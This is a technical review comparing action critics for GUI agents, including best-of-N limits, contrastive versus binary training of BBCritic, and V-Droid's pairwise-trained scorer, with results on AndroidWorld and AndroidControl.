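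Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, also found that more samples can make best-of-N worse when scores estimate a numerical reward. They construct cases in which the loss compared with the best possible policy is at least about $0.17\,\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$, where $\varepsilon$ measures the reward model's typical error. Quadrupling the number of samples therefore doubles this minimum loss. These are worst cases, and Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, re-examined the pessimistic view under different assumptions.

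### What happened with code and mathematics

Researchers have tested these limits more thoroughly on programs and mathematics problems than on GUI actions. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had language models write programs until one passed a set of basic tests, then checked that program with much more extensive tests. Some wrong programs passed the basic tests, and further attempts couldn't prevent this. Even with unlimited attempts, some weaker models would have been less accurate than GPT-4o was with one.

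They also penalized wrong programs. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. More attempts made the results worse because the models solved easy problems quickly, so later attempts went mostly to hard problems, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong.

The same should happen when a GUI agent keeps proposing actions until the critic accepts one. Suppose 60 percent of proposals are right on half of the steps and 5 percent are right on the other half, and the critic accepts 90 percent of right actions and 30 percent of wrong ones. An action accepted on the first attempt is right 59 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for one accepted on the sixth. For a payment or a deletion, it may be better to ask the user after a few rejections than to keep trying.

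Asking the critic several times about the same action is unlikely to help much. In the example, a majority vote over three independent verdicts would raise the ceiling only from 51 to 54 percent, because the critic would still accept half of the distractors. Real verdicts also aren't independent. Iyengar found that for a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems, at least six of eight language model judges accepted the answer as correct.

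Another risk of selecting at each step is that discarding a good step also discards everything that could have followed from it. In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, verifier-guided search beat repeated sampling when there were few samples but fell behind as the number of samples grew, because the verifiers misranked candidates and pruned valid solutions.

### Retrying and ranking on a live phone

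Sun and colleagues compared critics on AndroidWorld, with Qwen2.5-VL as the agent. Some critics ranked several candidates, while others used rejection sampling ("retries" in the table). There were 116 tasks, so each is worth 0.86 percentage points.

| Critic | Method | Task success | Gain in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 25.5% | – |
| GUI-Critic-R1 | Retries | 29.4% | 4.5 |
| GAIA | Retries | 27.2% | 2.0 |
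| GAIA | Ranking | 26.8% | 1.5 |
| BBCritic-3B | Ranking | 29.8% | 5.0 |
| BBCritic-7B | Ranking | 30.2% | 5.5 |

Sun and colleagues argue that binary critics "provide only accept/reject signals" and must therefore rely on retries, which fail when the critic rejects every proposal. They write that BBCritic's continuous scores suit ranking directly. But GAIA, a binary critic, already ranks by confidence in its original form. GUI-Critic-R1, another binary critic, did almost as well with retries as BBCritic did with ranking, finishing half a task behind the smaller BBCritic model and one task behind the larger.

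The differences are also too small to show reliably which critic is better. BBCritic-7B completed about four more tasks than GAIA did with ranking. If switching critics changed the outcome of 20 tasks at random, a difference of four or five tasks would be ordinary ($\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$). If Sun and colleagues again ranked GAIA's candidates by the logit of "Correct" alone, GAIA's result here has the same problem as its BBBench scores.

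Retries unsurprisingly worked about as well as ranking for GAIA. In the example, an agent that proposes up to eight actions and executes the first one accepted gets the same 51 percent as an agent that generates eight and picks randomly from those accepted, but it needs only 1.9 proposals on average. Dorner and colleagues proved more generally that if the ROC curve is concave, retrying with a well-chosen threshold is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average number of samples, and that both approach the same limit. Ranking is more practical in one respect, because the agent can generate all its candidates at once, while retries have to happen in sequence.

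GAIA's live gains are smaller than its offline results would suggest. With the same agent, the critic raised step success on AndroidControl by 3.2 points. If live tasks had eight independent steps, a task success rate of 25.5 percent would correspond to 84.3 percent per step. Adding 3.2 points per step would then raise task success to 34 percent, but it actually reached only about 27 percent.

One likely reason is that an agent's failures cluster in tasks it doesn't understand, where more candidates rarely include a right one. In an example Iyengar gives from mathematics, the language model Llama-3-8B solved each problem 27 percent of the time on average. If all the problems had been equally hard, ten attempts would have solved 96 percent of them. Ten attempts actually solved 61 percent, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. The critic's mistakes can also add up over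 a long task. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* starts from the observation that errors that look harmless at one step can grow into complete failures as a solution gets longer.

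## Can contrastive training recover the grades?

BBCritic, Sun and colleagues' critic, gives actions a continuous score, although its training data contain no grades. In their tests it selects actions better than binary critics do, but it still orders suboptimal actions and distractors barely better than chance. It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from its contrastive loss, because the choice of wrong examples also matters and the binary critic in the main comparison may have had an unsuitable set-up.

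### Matching an action to an instruction

BBCritic is based on Sun and colleagues' "Functional Equivalence Hypothesis" that an instruction and the best action for it express the same intent, one in words and the other as an operation on the screen. If so, a critic can score an action by how closely its meaning matches the instruction's, as an image search engine matches pictures to a typed query.

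The scoring works as follows:

1. An encoder reads the instruction and the current screenshot and turns them into a vector $v_i$.
2. The same encoder reads a candidate action and the screenshot and turns them into a vector $v_a$. For clicks and long presses, a red circle on the screenshot marks the target. Other actions use the plain screenshot.
3. The score is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $s(a) = \frac{v_i \cdot v_a}{\|v_i\|\,\|v_a\|}$, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

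The encoder is the 3- or 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, the model GAIA also started from. BBCritic uses the model's internal state at the end of the input as the vector, rather than having the model write an answer.

The differences between scores are small. In the YouTube example, Sun and colleagues list scores after dividing the similarities by the temperature of 0.02. The scores of 8.56 for the Subscribe button and 5.28 for typing empty text therefore correspond to similarities of 0.171 and 0.106. All the similarities for that page fall within a range of less than 0.07, on a scale from −1 to 1.

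The hypothesis suits low-level instructions such as "click the confirm button", which practically name the action. In a high-level task, the best next action may express only a small part of the intent. If the user wants a sweater and the phone shows the home screen, the right action is to open the shopping app. The encoder has to infer this subgoal from the instruction and the screenshot. Sun and colleagues include the history of earlier actions in their general definition of a critic but don't mention it when describing the encoder's inputs. Without a history, BBCritic could detect that the sweater is already in the cart only if the screen showed it.

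An action can also be closely related in meaning without making progress, so training has to teach the encoder to give low scores to some of these actions, like clicking the cart icon.

### Everything except the recorded action counts as wrong

BBCritic's training has two stages, each with about 190,000 recorded steps from AndroidControl and GUI-Odyssey. In both stages, only the recorded action counts as correct.

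Stage 1 trains the critic to pick the recorded action over other possible actions on the page. A program detects the buttons, links and text fields in the screenshot and uses all of them except the recorded target as negatives. Simple rules add scrolling, typing and similar actions, bringing the total to about 58 negatives per step. For stage 2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B proposes 64 actions per step, and those that differ from the recorded action, about 25 per step, become hard negatives.

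These labels are binary, like GAIA's. Sun and colleagues write that stage 2 targets the boundary between suboptimal actions and distractors, but both are labeled "wrong". Any correct ordering of the two must therefore come from differences between recordings or from Qwen2.5-VL's earlier training.

The missing grades also limited the choice of loss. Sun and colleagues explain that ordinal regression, which learns from ranked categories, needs labels they didn't have. A listwise loss with only one correct action is the same as InfoNCE.

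With richer labels, a contrastive loss could treat several actions as right. *EVOKE* (2026), a method for training agents to rank their own actions, does this. The main part of its loss adds up the softmax probabilities $P(a)$ of all the right actions $a_1^+, a_2^+, \dots$ before taking the logarithm:

$$-\log\left(P(a_1^+) + P(a_2^+) + \dots\right).$$

One high-scoring right action is enough to make this loss small, so *EVOKE* adds a term that compares every right action with every wrong one. If annotators marked all actions that advance the task, as they did for GUI-Shepherd, training with the added term would raise the scores of both "Buy Now" and "Add to Cart" and lower that of the cart icon. This would train the critic to separate actions that advance the task from those that don't, a distinction missing from BBCritic's labels.

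### Two losses on the same data

To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, Sun and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter BBCritic with BCE and with InfoNCE on the same examples. They varied the number of negatives per step from 2 to 16 and kept all other settings fixed. The table shows step success on AndroidControl and the margin, the average score of right actions minus the average score of wrong ones.

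| Loss | Negatives per step | Step success | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCE | 2 | 54.4% | +0.24 |
| BCE | 16 | 50.8% | −0.30 |
| InfoNCE | 2 | 65.6% | +0.78 |
| InfoNCE | 16 | 66.4% | +0.96 |

InfoNCE is ahead by 11 points with two negatives and by almost 16 points with sixteen. These gaps are too large to dismiss as noise. In the main AndroidControl results, the agent reached 57.9 percent without a critic, so the BCE critic seems to have made the agent worse.

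But a collapse of the four grades can't explain how badly the BCE critic did, because a critic that merged them into right and wrong would still have a positive margin. With 16 negatives the margin is negative, which means that wrong actions scored higher on average than right ones. In theory, adding negatives from the same source lowers all of an ideal BCE critic's scores by the same amount, so the ranking and the margin don't change. The decline therefore suggests that training never came close to the optimum.

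Class imbalance is a likely cause. Suppose there are 16 wrong actions for each right one and all scores start at zero, which BCE treats as a 50 percent chance of being correct. The wrong actions' scores then get a total downward push of 8 (0.5 each), while the right action's score gets an upward push of 0.5. Early training therefore mostly teaches the critic to lower every score. Adding a constant bias of $-\log 16 \approx -2.8$ to all the scores fixes this, because every action then starts with a probability of 1/17 and the total push is 0.94 in each direction. Giving the right action 16 times the weight would also balance the pushes, without the bias.

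Cosine similarity makes the problem worse. Without a bias, BCE can give an action less than a 50 percent chance of being correct only if its similarity to the instruction is negative, which is hard to get when both vectors come from the same screenshot. InfoNCE uses only the differences between scores, so BBCritic's 5.28 for typing an empty text works as a low score on its page. BCE without a bias would convert the same score to a 99.5 percent chance of being correct.

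### Could BCE have done better?

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) had already dealt with this problem in matching images to captions. In *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, they trained a model, SigLIP, with a binary loss on cosine similarities. They compared every image in a batch with every caption, so a batch of 32,000 pairs gave each image one right caption and almost 32,000 wrong ones. Because the wrong pairs dominate the loss at the start of training, they added a learned bias that starts at −10. They also used a learned temperature.

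With these additions, the binary loss did better than the softmax loss for batches below about 16,000 pairs and about as well for larger ones, so sixteen negatives are clearly not too many for a binary loss in general. SigLIP's setting was easier in some respects, though, because a caption for a random other image is usually an obvious mismatch and because it trained on billions of examples.

The bias and temperature settings can greatly affect results. *X-Ego* (2025) applies the same kind of loss to first-person videos of teams. Its accuracy on a task about a player's teammates was 13.9 percent with a starting bias of zero and 17.0 percent with −3, but fell to 1.4 percent with a bias of −10 and an unsuitable temperature. *Global Minimizers of Sigmoid Contrastive Loss* (2025) reports that a trainable bias and temperature clearly beat fixed ones on synthetic data.

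Sun and colleagues mention SigLIP in their background on image search but don't report trying class weights, a bias or a different temperature for BCE. Nor do they report a version that answers "correct" or "wrong" and ranks actions by log-odds, which would be closer to GAIA. They trained BCE with the settings they had chosen for InfoNCE, which keeps the comparison tidy but doesn't show how well BCE does with its own settings. Their result is good evidence that InfoNCE is easier to get working. A BCE critic with a bias and its own temperature might close much of the gap, and testing one would take little compute.

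Sun and colleagues write that this comparison, in which InfoNCE reached 66.4 percent, used stage 1 data. But in a separate experiment, BBCritic trained on stage 1 alone reached only 61.3 percent. Either the full set of 58 negatives works worse than 16, which would contradict the claim that InfoNCE keeps benefiting from more negatives, or the two experiments differed in some other way, for example because one included stage 2 data.

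In another test, Sun and colleagues flipped some training labels at random. The binary critic's margin and step success fell sharply, while BBCritic's hardly changed. But random flips don't change the ideal ranking, and the test doesn't cover the systematic labelling errors that can reverse it. If the binary critic was already poorly set up, that may also explain its sensitivity to noise.

### Plausible mistakes make better training examples

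The choice of negatives affects BBCritic's performance by several points, and most of the benefit comes from the plausible mistakes in stage 2. With both stages, the smaller model reaches 66.5 percent step success on AndroidControl, compared with 64.3 percent without stage 1 and 61.3 percent without stage 2. Stage 1 adds only about 2 points here and 1 point on GUI-Odyssey, although Sun and colleagues call both stages necessary.

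The source of those mistakes also matters. When Sun and colleagues took the hard negatives from elements that the stage 1 critic had wrongly scored highly, the critic picked the recorded action in 60.5 percent of steps. When they took the same number of negatives from an agent's proposals, it did so in 66.2 percent. They suggest that the agent's proposals add something new, whereas the other negatives had already appeared in stage 1.

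Another contrastive critic also needed plausible mistakes as negatives. *IntentScore* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) first trained a small critic for desktop agents with InfoNCE alone, using actions from other examples in the batch as negatives. The critic learned which actions suit a given screen, but its average scores for right and wrong actions differed by only 0.005. Adding a loss that requires the right action to outscore harder negatives by a set margin increased the gap to 0.046. These negatives were actions from neighbouring steps and mistakes labelled by people.

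On OSWorld, an agent choosing among three candidates completed 45.2 percent of tasks without the critic, 48.0 percent with the InfoNCE-only version and 52.1 percent with the finished version. A contrastive loss by itself evidently teaches a critic to tell the right examples from whatever wrong ones the developers supply, rather than what is correct.

Chen and colleagues also report that binary classification ordered only 7.3 percent of pairs correctly. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the classifier must have reversed most pairs or given them equal scores, since their test counts ties as failures. This result is weak evidence about the loss, because their binary classifier had a different architecture.

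An agent's mistakes become riskier to use as negatives as the agent improves. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent produces negatives closer to the recorded action. More of these will be valid alternatives, and BBCritic's low temperature makes training against them especially harmful.

### Offline gains and their baselines

Wang et al. and Sun et al. both tested their critics by having them choose among eight candidate actions on recorded tasks. The table shows step success rates, in percent, with GAIA's second-round critic and the larger BBCritic.

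| Test | Agent | Alone → with GAIA | Alone → with BBCritic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidControl, high-level | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.6 → 63.8 (+3.2) | 57.9 → 67.7 (+9.8) |
| AndroidControl, high-level | UI-TARS-1.5 | 55.8 → 65.6 (+9.8) | 56.6 → 70.6 (+14.0) |
| AndroidControl, low-level | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 81.8 → 81.8 (0) | 81.2 → 87.4 (+6.2) |
| AndroidControl, low-level | UI-TARS-1.5 | 72.2 → 79.2 (+7.0) | 69.2 → 81.7 (+12.5) |
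| GUI-Odyssey | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 40.2 → 44.8 (+4.6) | 47.2 → 62.5 (+15.3) |
| GUI-Odyssey | UI-TARS-1.5 | 32.9 → 50.2 (+17.3) | 50.5 → 66.4 (+15.9) |

BBCritic has the larger gain in five of the six rows. But each group ran the agents itself, and the same agent had quite different success rates without a critic in the two sets of runs. On GUI-Odyssey, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the right type of action in 52.7 percent of steps for Wang and colleagues and 75.7 percent for Sun and colleagues. A gap that large must come from differences in the prompts, the test steps or the matching rules. GAIA has the larger gain in the last row, but its agent started from a much lower success rate, which left more mistakes to correct.

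The candidates also differed. Wang and colleagues sampled only from the agent's more probable outputs, while Sun and colleagues don't mention such a limit. A wider range of candidates is more likely to include a correct one. In the low-level tests, GAIA received only the overall instruction, although the agent also had the instruction for that step. BBCritic apparently received the step instruction, which makes its task much easier.

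The fairest comparison is probably the one using UI-TARS-1.5 on the high-level version of AndroidControl, where the agent's success rates without a critic were within a point of each other. BBCritic's final result is 5 points higher than GAIA's, even though GAIA was trained on examples from UI-TARS and BBCritic was not. Sun and colleagues list GAIA's gain in this test as 7.4 points instead of 9.8, apparently because they subtracted the success rate of the older UI-TARS-1.0.

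BBCritic also seems to get closer to the ceiling. If Pass@8 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B is about 75 percent on AndroidControl, BBCritic closes a little over half of the gap between the agent alone and that ceiling, while GAIA closes about a fifth. So BBCritic is probably the better selector on recorded phone tasks. This doesn't show that the loss is the reason, because the two critics also differ in their negatives, their read-out and the red circle on the screenshot. On AndroidWorld, where Sun and colleagues ran both critics themselves, using BBCritic led to only about four more completed tasks than using GAIA.

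### From phones to websites and desktops

BBCritic's training data come only from phones, but the critic also helps on other platforms. On ScreenSpotV2, which tests whether an agent can find the element that an instruction describes, the larger BBCritic raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 66.8 to 81.0 percent. Wang and colleagues found that GAIA raised the same agent's accuracy from 65.0 to 71.1 percent. BBCritic's largest gain was on website icons, from 50.7 to 76.7 percent.

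GAIA gained slightly more in only one category, phone icons, with 8.5 points against 8.2. Sun and colleagues suspect that encoding an action as a single vector loses some information about its exact position.

ScreenSpotV2 suits BBCritic because each instruction describes a single element. Mind2Web is harder, with longer tasks recorded on real websites. On Mind2Web, BBCritic raised accuracy from 57.5 to 61.9 percent without training on websites, and to 64.8 percent with it. More than half of the gain therefore carried over from training on phones. Neither test has graded answers, so they can't show whether BBCritic's ordering of the lower grades also carries over.

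Sun and colleagues have tested BBCritic only for selecting among candidates. They propose using its scores to filter training data, to reward agents during reinforcement learning and to decide when an agent should reconsider. All three uses require comparing scores across pages, but InfoNCE doesn't determine the overall level of the scores on each page, so they would probably need calibration first.

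### Learning from the next screen

*Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) takes a different contrastive approach, in which a critic learns to predict the next screen while it learns to choose between actions. Earlier systems that predict screens, known as world models, generate a picture or a web page of the predicted screen for each candidate and then judge it. This is slow, and the predicted screen often looks too much like the current one. The newer critic predicts a vector that summarises the next screen, and only during training.

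The agent proposes three actions, and the critic reads all three in one prompt, together with the goal, the screenshot and the last six actions. It then assigns a probability to each of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, which stand for the candidates. Training raises the probability of the candidate that matches the recording, and the candidates appear in random order so that the critic can't favour a position. If no candidate matches, the critic learns to keep the agent's first choice.

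At the same time, a second output learns to predict the vector of the screen that came next. A contrastive loss pulls the prediction towards that vector and away from the vectors of the current screen and up to 384 screens from other steps. Using the current screen as a negative makes the critic less likely to predict by default that nothing changes. Yu and colleagues discard this output after training, so choosing an action takes a single pass through the model.

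The table shows step success on AndroidControl and task success on AndroidWorld, in percent.

| Agent | AndroidControl, alone | With critic | AndroidWorld, alone | With critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 59.8 | 58.5 | 54.5 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 57.3 | 61.1 | 58.9 | 63.4 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 40.4 | 42.0 | 15.2 | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55.6 | 57.1 | 27.7 | 40.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | – | 42.0 | 46.4 |

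All five agents completed 5 to 14 more of the 112 live tasks with the critic. The offline gains were smaller, and GPT-5.6 got slightly worse on AndroidControl. On GUI-Odyssey, which wasn't in the training data, the two agents tested gained 1 point or less. The critic added less than half a second per step in the offline tests, whereas generating pictures of the next screen takes minutes with some agents.

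Most of the live improvement doesn't come from predicting the next screen. Yu and colleagues added the parts one at a time, with Qwen3-VL-8B as the agent:

| Version | AndroidWorld task success |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 27.7% |
| Critic that only chooses among candidates | 36.4% |
| Also predicts the next screen, without contrast | 38.2% |
| Also predicts the next screen, with contrast | 40.2% |

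These percentages correspond to 31, 40, 42 and 45 completed tasks. Of the 14 extra tasks, nine came from learning to choose, two from predicting the next screen, and three from the contrastive loss. Differences of two or three tasks in a single run could easily be due to chance. Yu and colleagues didn't include a binary critic in their comparison, so the results don't show whether choosing among candidates in one prompt works better than scoring each one separately.

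The system uses the critic only when the agent's confidence is low, so high-confidence mistakes go unchecked. The critic also never reviews a decision to end the task.

Predicting outcomes could in principle help separate suboptimal actions from distractors, because the difference often becomes visible only on the next screen. But this critic learns only where the recorded action leads. If the recording shows a click on "Buy Now", it doesn't contain the screens that would have followed a click on "Add to Cart" or the cart icon. To collect those screens, a developer would have to execute the alternatives in an emulator, as BBBench's annotators did for disputed grades.

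## Do critics that compare candidates choose better?

Critics that learn from comparisons, or that compare candidates when choosing, have done well in several tests. But these tests rarely include a binary critic built on the same model and data, so it is hard to tell how much of the success comes from comparing.

### A scale learned from comparisons

Suppose people look at two candidate actions at a time and choose the better one. The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn such choices into scores. It assumes that each action $a$ has a score $s(a)$ and that

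$$P(a_1 \text{ beats } a_2) = \sigma(s_1 - s_2),$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. For a comparison that $a_1$ wins, the loss is $-\log \sigma(s_1 - s_2)$. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and training pushes the winner up and the loser down with a gradient of 0.5 each. If the winner already leads by 2, the gradient is only 0.12. If it trails by 2, the gradient is 0.88.

On the sweater page, suppose 80 percent of people prefer "Buy Now" to "Add to Cart", and 90 percent prefer "Add to Cart" to the cart icon. The loss is lowest when the score differences reproduce these percentages, so the differences are $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.4$ and $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2$. If the cart icon scores 0, "Add to Cart" scores 2.2 and "Buy Now" scores 3.6. The model then predicts that 97 percent of people would prefer "Buy Now" to the cart icon, although nobody compared the two.

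Nobody had to give an action a number or a grade. The size of the gap between two actions' scores comes from how often people disagree about which action is better. If everyone agreed, minimizing the loss would keep widening the gap, and its size would mostly depend on how long training lasted.

Adding the same amount to every score on a page doesn't change the loss, so the overall level of the scores is arbitrary, as with InfoNCE. The two losses are identical when there are two candidates and the temperature is 1.

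### Do pairs contain more than yes-or-no labels?

Critics that compare candidates can choose better, because comparisons can capture differences that right-or-wrong labels miss. For example, a person can prefer "Add to Cart" to the cart icon even if a matching program would label both "wrong". But developers of GUI critics usually make their pairs from a single right action per step, which is marked as better than every other action on the page, so no pair compares two of the other actions.

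Let $\pi(a)$ again be the share of recordings of a page in which $a$ is the recorded action. Action $a$ wins in a share $\pi(a)/(\pi(a)+\pi(b))$ of the pairs that contain $a$ and $b$, so the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest at $s(a) = \log \pi(a) + c$. InfoNCE has the same optimum, and BCE ranks the actions in the same order. Turning yes-or-no labels into pairs adds no information about the lower grades.

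Training on pairs helps with class imbalance, a likely reason for BCE's poor results in Sun and colleagues' experiment. Each pair pushes one action's score up and another's down by the same amount, however many wrong actions the page has.

Conversely, a developer can train a binary classifier on real comparisons by labeling every winner "correct" and every loser "wrong", without recording which actions were paired. In the sweater example, if people compare each pair equally often, "Buy Now" wins 89 percent of its comparisons, "Add to Cart" 55 percent and the cart icon 6 percent. A BCE critic that learned these win rates would rank the three actions correctly.

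The classifier can misrank actions that are compared with different alternatives. Suppose "Add to Cart" is compared only with "Buy Now" and wins 20 percent of the time. A cart icon compared only with absurd actions might win 80 percent of the time and rank higher. The Bradley-Terry loss corrects for the strength of the alternatives, provided that some comparisons connect the two groups of actions. This correction is unnecessary when every candidate on a page is compared with every other.

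### Calls needed to choose

A critic trained on pairs can still score each candidate alone when it is in use, just as a binary critic does. The table shows how many times the critic has to run under different procedures.

| Procedure | Calls for N candidates | 8 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each candidate alone | $N$ | 8 | 50 |
| Knockout tournament | $N-1$ | 7 | 49 |
| Compare every pair once | $N(N-1)/2$ | 28 | 1,225 |
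| Compare every pair in both orders | $N(N-1)$ | 56 | 2,450 |
| Read the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing each pair in both orders guards against a model that favours whichever action comes first. A knockout tournament needs far fewer comparisons than comparing every pair, but one wrong comparison can eliminate the best action. With eight candidates, the best action has to win three rounds, so if it has a 90 percent chance of winning each, it wins the tournament only 73 percent of the time. Pairwise results can also be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which cannot happen when each action has a single score.

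### V-Droid scores every action on the screen

*V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on pairs and uses it for most of the agent's work. A program, rather than an agent, generates the candidates. It reads the description of the screen that Android provides for accessibility tools and lists every click, long press, scroll and text entry the screen allows. It always adds six more actions: open an app, wait, go to the home screen, go back, finish the task and answer the user. The critic scores an average of 50.3 actions per step. Its best possible performance therefore depends on how often this list, rather than an agent's proposals, contains a right action.

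The critic is Llama-3.1-8B, a language model that reads the screen as text. For each action, it receives the task, a summary of the steps so far, the contents of the screen, and a question asking whether the action is helpful. A small additional layer converts the critic's next-word probabilities into a score, without the critic writing an answer. V-Droid then executes the action with the highest score. If that action needs text, such as a search term, another language model call supplies it. Dai and colleagues estimate from 2,000 recorded tasks that this happens for about one action in eight.

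The prompts for scoring the 50 actions are almost identical up to the final question, so the system processes the shared part once and reuses the result. On a single graphics card, this cut the time per decision from 7.8 seconds to 1.0. With two cards, a whole step takes 4.3 seconds, including 3.0 seconds for GPT-4 to update the summary.

In training, the right action on each page forms a pair with every other action on the list, and the critic learns from these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The data came in four rounds:

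1. People chose the right action at each step, which took about five hours and gave 9,000 pairs.
2. In the later rounds, the critic carried out new tasks itself, and people corrected its mistakes. This reduced the work from about four minutes per task to one and brought the total to 110,000 pairs.

Dai and colleagues used the distribution of the critic's scores to find the steps that needed checking. One high score among many low ones usually meant the choice was right, while several similar scores suggested a mistake. This test classified 76 and 71 percent of the steps correctly in the last two rounds.

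The training data also includes pairs from screens that the agent reaches by mistake, where the best action is the one that undoes the mistake. Adding these pairs raised task success on AndroidWorld from 52.2 to 59.5 percent. They make up only about 2.5 percent of the data, because with too many of them the agent kept pressing Back.

Success on AndroidWorld rose with each round of data, from 15.0 percent to 37.5, 47.4 and then 59.5 percent. V-Droid also completed 38.3 percent of tasks on AndroidLab and 49 percent on MobileAgentBench, two other live phone benchmarks. These results were 2 to 9 points above the best earlier agents. Dai and colleagues excluded the apps of AndroidLab and MobileAgentBench from the training data but treat AndroidWorld as similar to that data, so the other two results are better evidence of how well the critic generalizes.

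### What explains V-Droid's lead?

To test the design, Dai and colleagues trained the same language model in three ways on the same 1,100 steps. They also tried language models without this training. The table shows task success on AndroidWorld.

| Design | Model | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each action, trained on pairs (V-Droid) | Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4% |
| Picks a number from the list, trained on right answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 35.8% |
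| Writes the action, trained on right answers | Llama-3.1-8B | 27.4% |
| Scores each action, untrained | GPT-4 | 34.5% |
| Writes the action, untrained | GPT-4 | 29.6% |
| Scores each action, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | 0% |

V-Droid completed 13 or 14 more of the 116 tasks than the version that picks from the list. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the two versions differ in at least two ways. V-Droid judges each action in a separate call and learns from about 50 pairs per step, while the other version learns from one answer per step.

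Dai and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the pairs, which they say multiply the training data. But the pairs add no labels, since each step still has one right action. A verifier trained with BCE could learn from the same 50 prompts, with "yes" for the right action and "no" for the rest, and the comparison doesn't include one. V-Droid's result is therefore good evidence for scoring every available action separately, but much weaker evidence for training on pairs.

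When GPT-4 scored actions by its logit for "Yes", it often gave high scores to several actions or low scores to all of them. Low scores for all actions don't necessarily matter, because V-Droid's rule uses only the order of the scores. Several nearly equal high scores are a bigger problem, especially with 50 candidates, because they leave the choice close to chance. Even so, GPT-4 completed about six more tasks by scoring actions than by writing them.

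The summary of past events matters as much as the critic's design. When Dai and colleagues replaced GPT-4's summaries with ones written by fixed rules, the final system's success rate fell from 59.5 to 46.1 percent, and with only a list of past actions, to 40.0 percent. The critic alone therefore doesn't explain V-Droid's lead over other agents.

### One judge, eight proposals

*GTA1* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that reads all the candidates together. A general model, OpenAI's o3 or GPT-5, plans the next step and proposes eight actions in words, such as "click the Format button". The judge, which can be the same model, receives the proposals, the goal, the history and the screenshot, and returns the number of the best proposal. If that action is a click, another model finds where on the screen to click.

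The judge has no special training. Its instructions list criteria such as whether the action brings the goal closer and whether it is possible on the current screen. Yang, Li and colleagues also instruct the judge not to favour an idea because several proposals share it, which should keep the selection from becoming a majority vote.

With o3 on OSWorld, the judge raised task success from 41.3 to 43.4 percent with a 50-step limit, and from 43.4 to 45.2 percent with a 100-step limit. Choosing among eight proposals helped about as much as doubling the step limit. The effect can be larger for a weaker agent. UI-TARS-1.5-7B did better with 15 steps and 32 proposals per step than with 100 steps and one proposal per step. These tests compare the judge with no selection, so they don't show whether reading the proposals together works better than scoring them one by one.

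### When every candidate is useless

Wu and colleagues wanted OS-Oracle to measure each action against a fixed standard of correctness because, they argue, a pairwise critic must prefer one of two actions even when both are useless.

The same problem affects judges that choose from a longer list. In one of GTA1's failures, the user asked for 50 search results per page, a change the benchmark treats as impossible. None of the proposals could work, but the judge selected one and the agent carried on. The instructions for GPT-5 allow it to explain that no proposal is effective but still require it to choose one.

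Allowing ties doesn't solve this, because two actions can tie whether both are excellent or both are useless. A "neither" option solves it if the training data include cases where "neither" is the right answer. The critic of Yu and colleagues has a limited version of this option. It learns to keep the agent's first choice when no candidate matches the recording, so the agent still executes something.

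A minimum score for accepting an action is unreliable with Bradley-Terry scores, because their overall level can differ from page to page. A developer could instead always include a reference action among the candidates, such as going back or asking the user, and compare the other scores with it. If going back scores 1.0 and the agent's best proposal scores 0.3, the system goes back.

V-Droid already has such reference actions, since "go back" and "finish the task" are on every list. Its critic can reject all the buttons on a page by ranking "go back" first. Wu and colleagues' objection therefore applies mainly to critics that rank only an agent's own proposals. Adding one or two standard actions to those proposals would be an easy fix, although the critic would need training examples in which those actions should rank first.

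### Ranking places to click

*Measure Twice, Click Once* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic on graded scores to rank a whole list of candidates. The task is narrower than choosing an action, because the model only has to find the exact point to click for an on-screen element that the instruction describes.

A single model first proposes several points, which a program draws on the screenshot as numbered markers. In a second turn, the same model acts as critic and ranks the markers from best to worst. The system then clicks the top-ranked point.

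The quality of each point is $e^{-d^2/2\sigma^2}$, where $d$ is its distance from the centre of the target and $\sigma$ is here a fixed distance. A point at the centre scores 1, one at a distance of $\sigma$ scores 0.61, and one at $2\sigma$ scores 0.14. During reinforcement learning, the critic receives one reward for the quality of its first choice and another for the NDCG of its whole ranking. The ranking reward counts for more as the model's proposals improve.

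The table shows results for Qwen3-VL-4B on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with dense, high-resolution screens from professional software. The last column is the second result divided by the first.

| Training | At least one of five points is right | First-ranked point is right | Critic's success when a right point exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 29.3% | 71% |
| Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 58.4% | 53.4% | 91% |
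| Full method | 59.8% | 56.4% | 94% |

Wang, Li and colleagues tested the ranking reward by removing it and keeping the reward for the first choice. Accuracy fell from 67.3 to 64.9 percent, while the share of cases with at least one right point fell only from 70.0 to 69.3 percent, so most of the loss came from worse selection. Learning to order the whole list seems to help a critic choose the top candidate, though the gain is modest.

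Wang, Li and colleagues also found that general models could reject random points but had trouble telling the target from the model's own wrong proposals, which usually land on real buttons nearby. This fits BBCritic's evidence that plausible mistakes make the most useful training examples.

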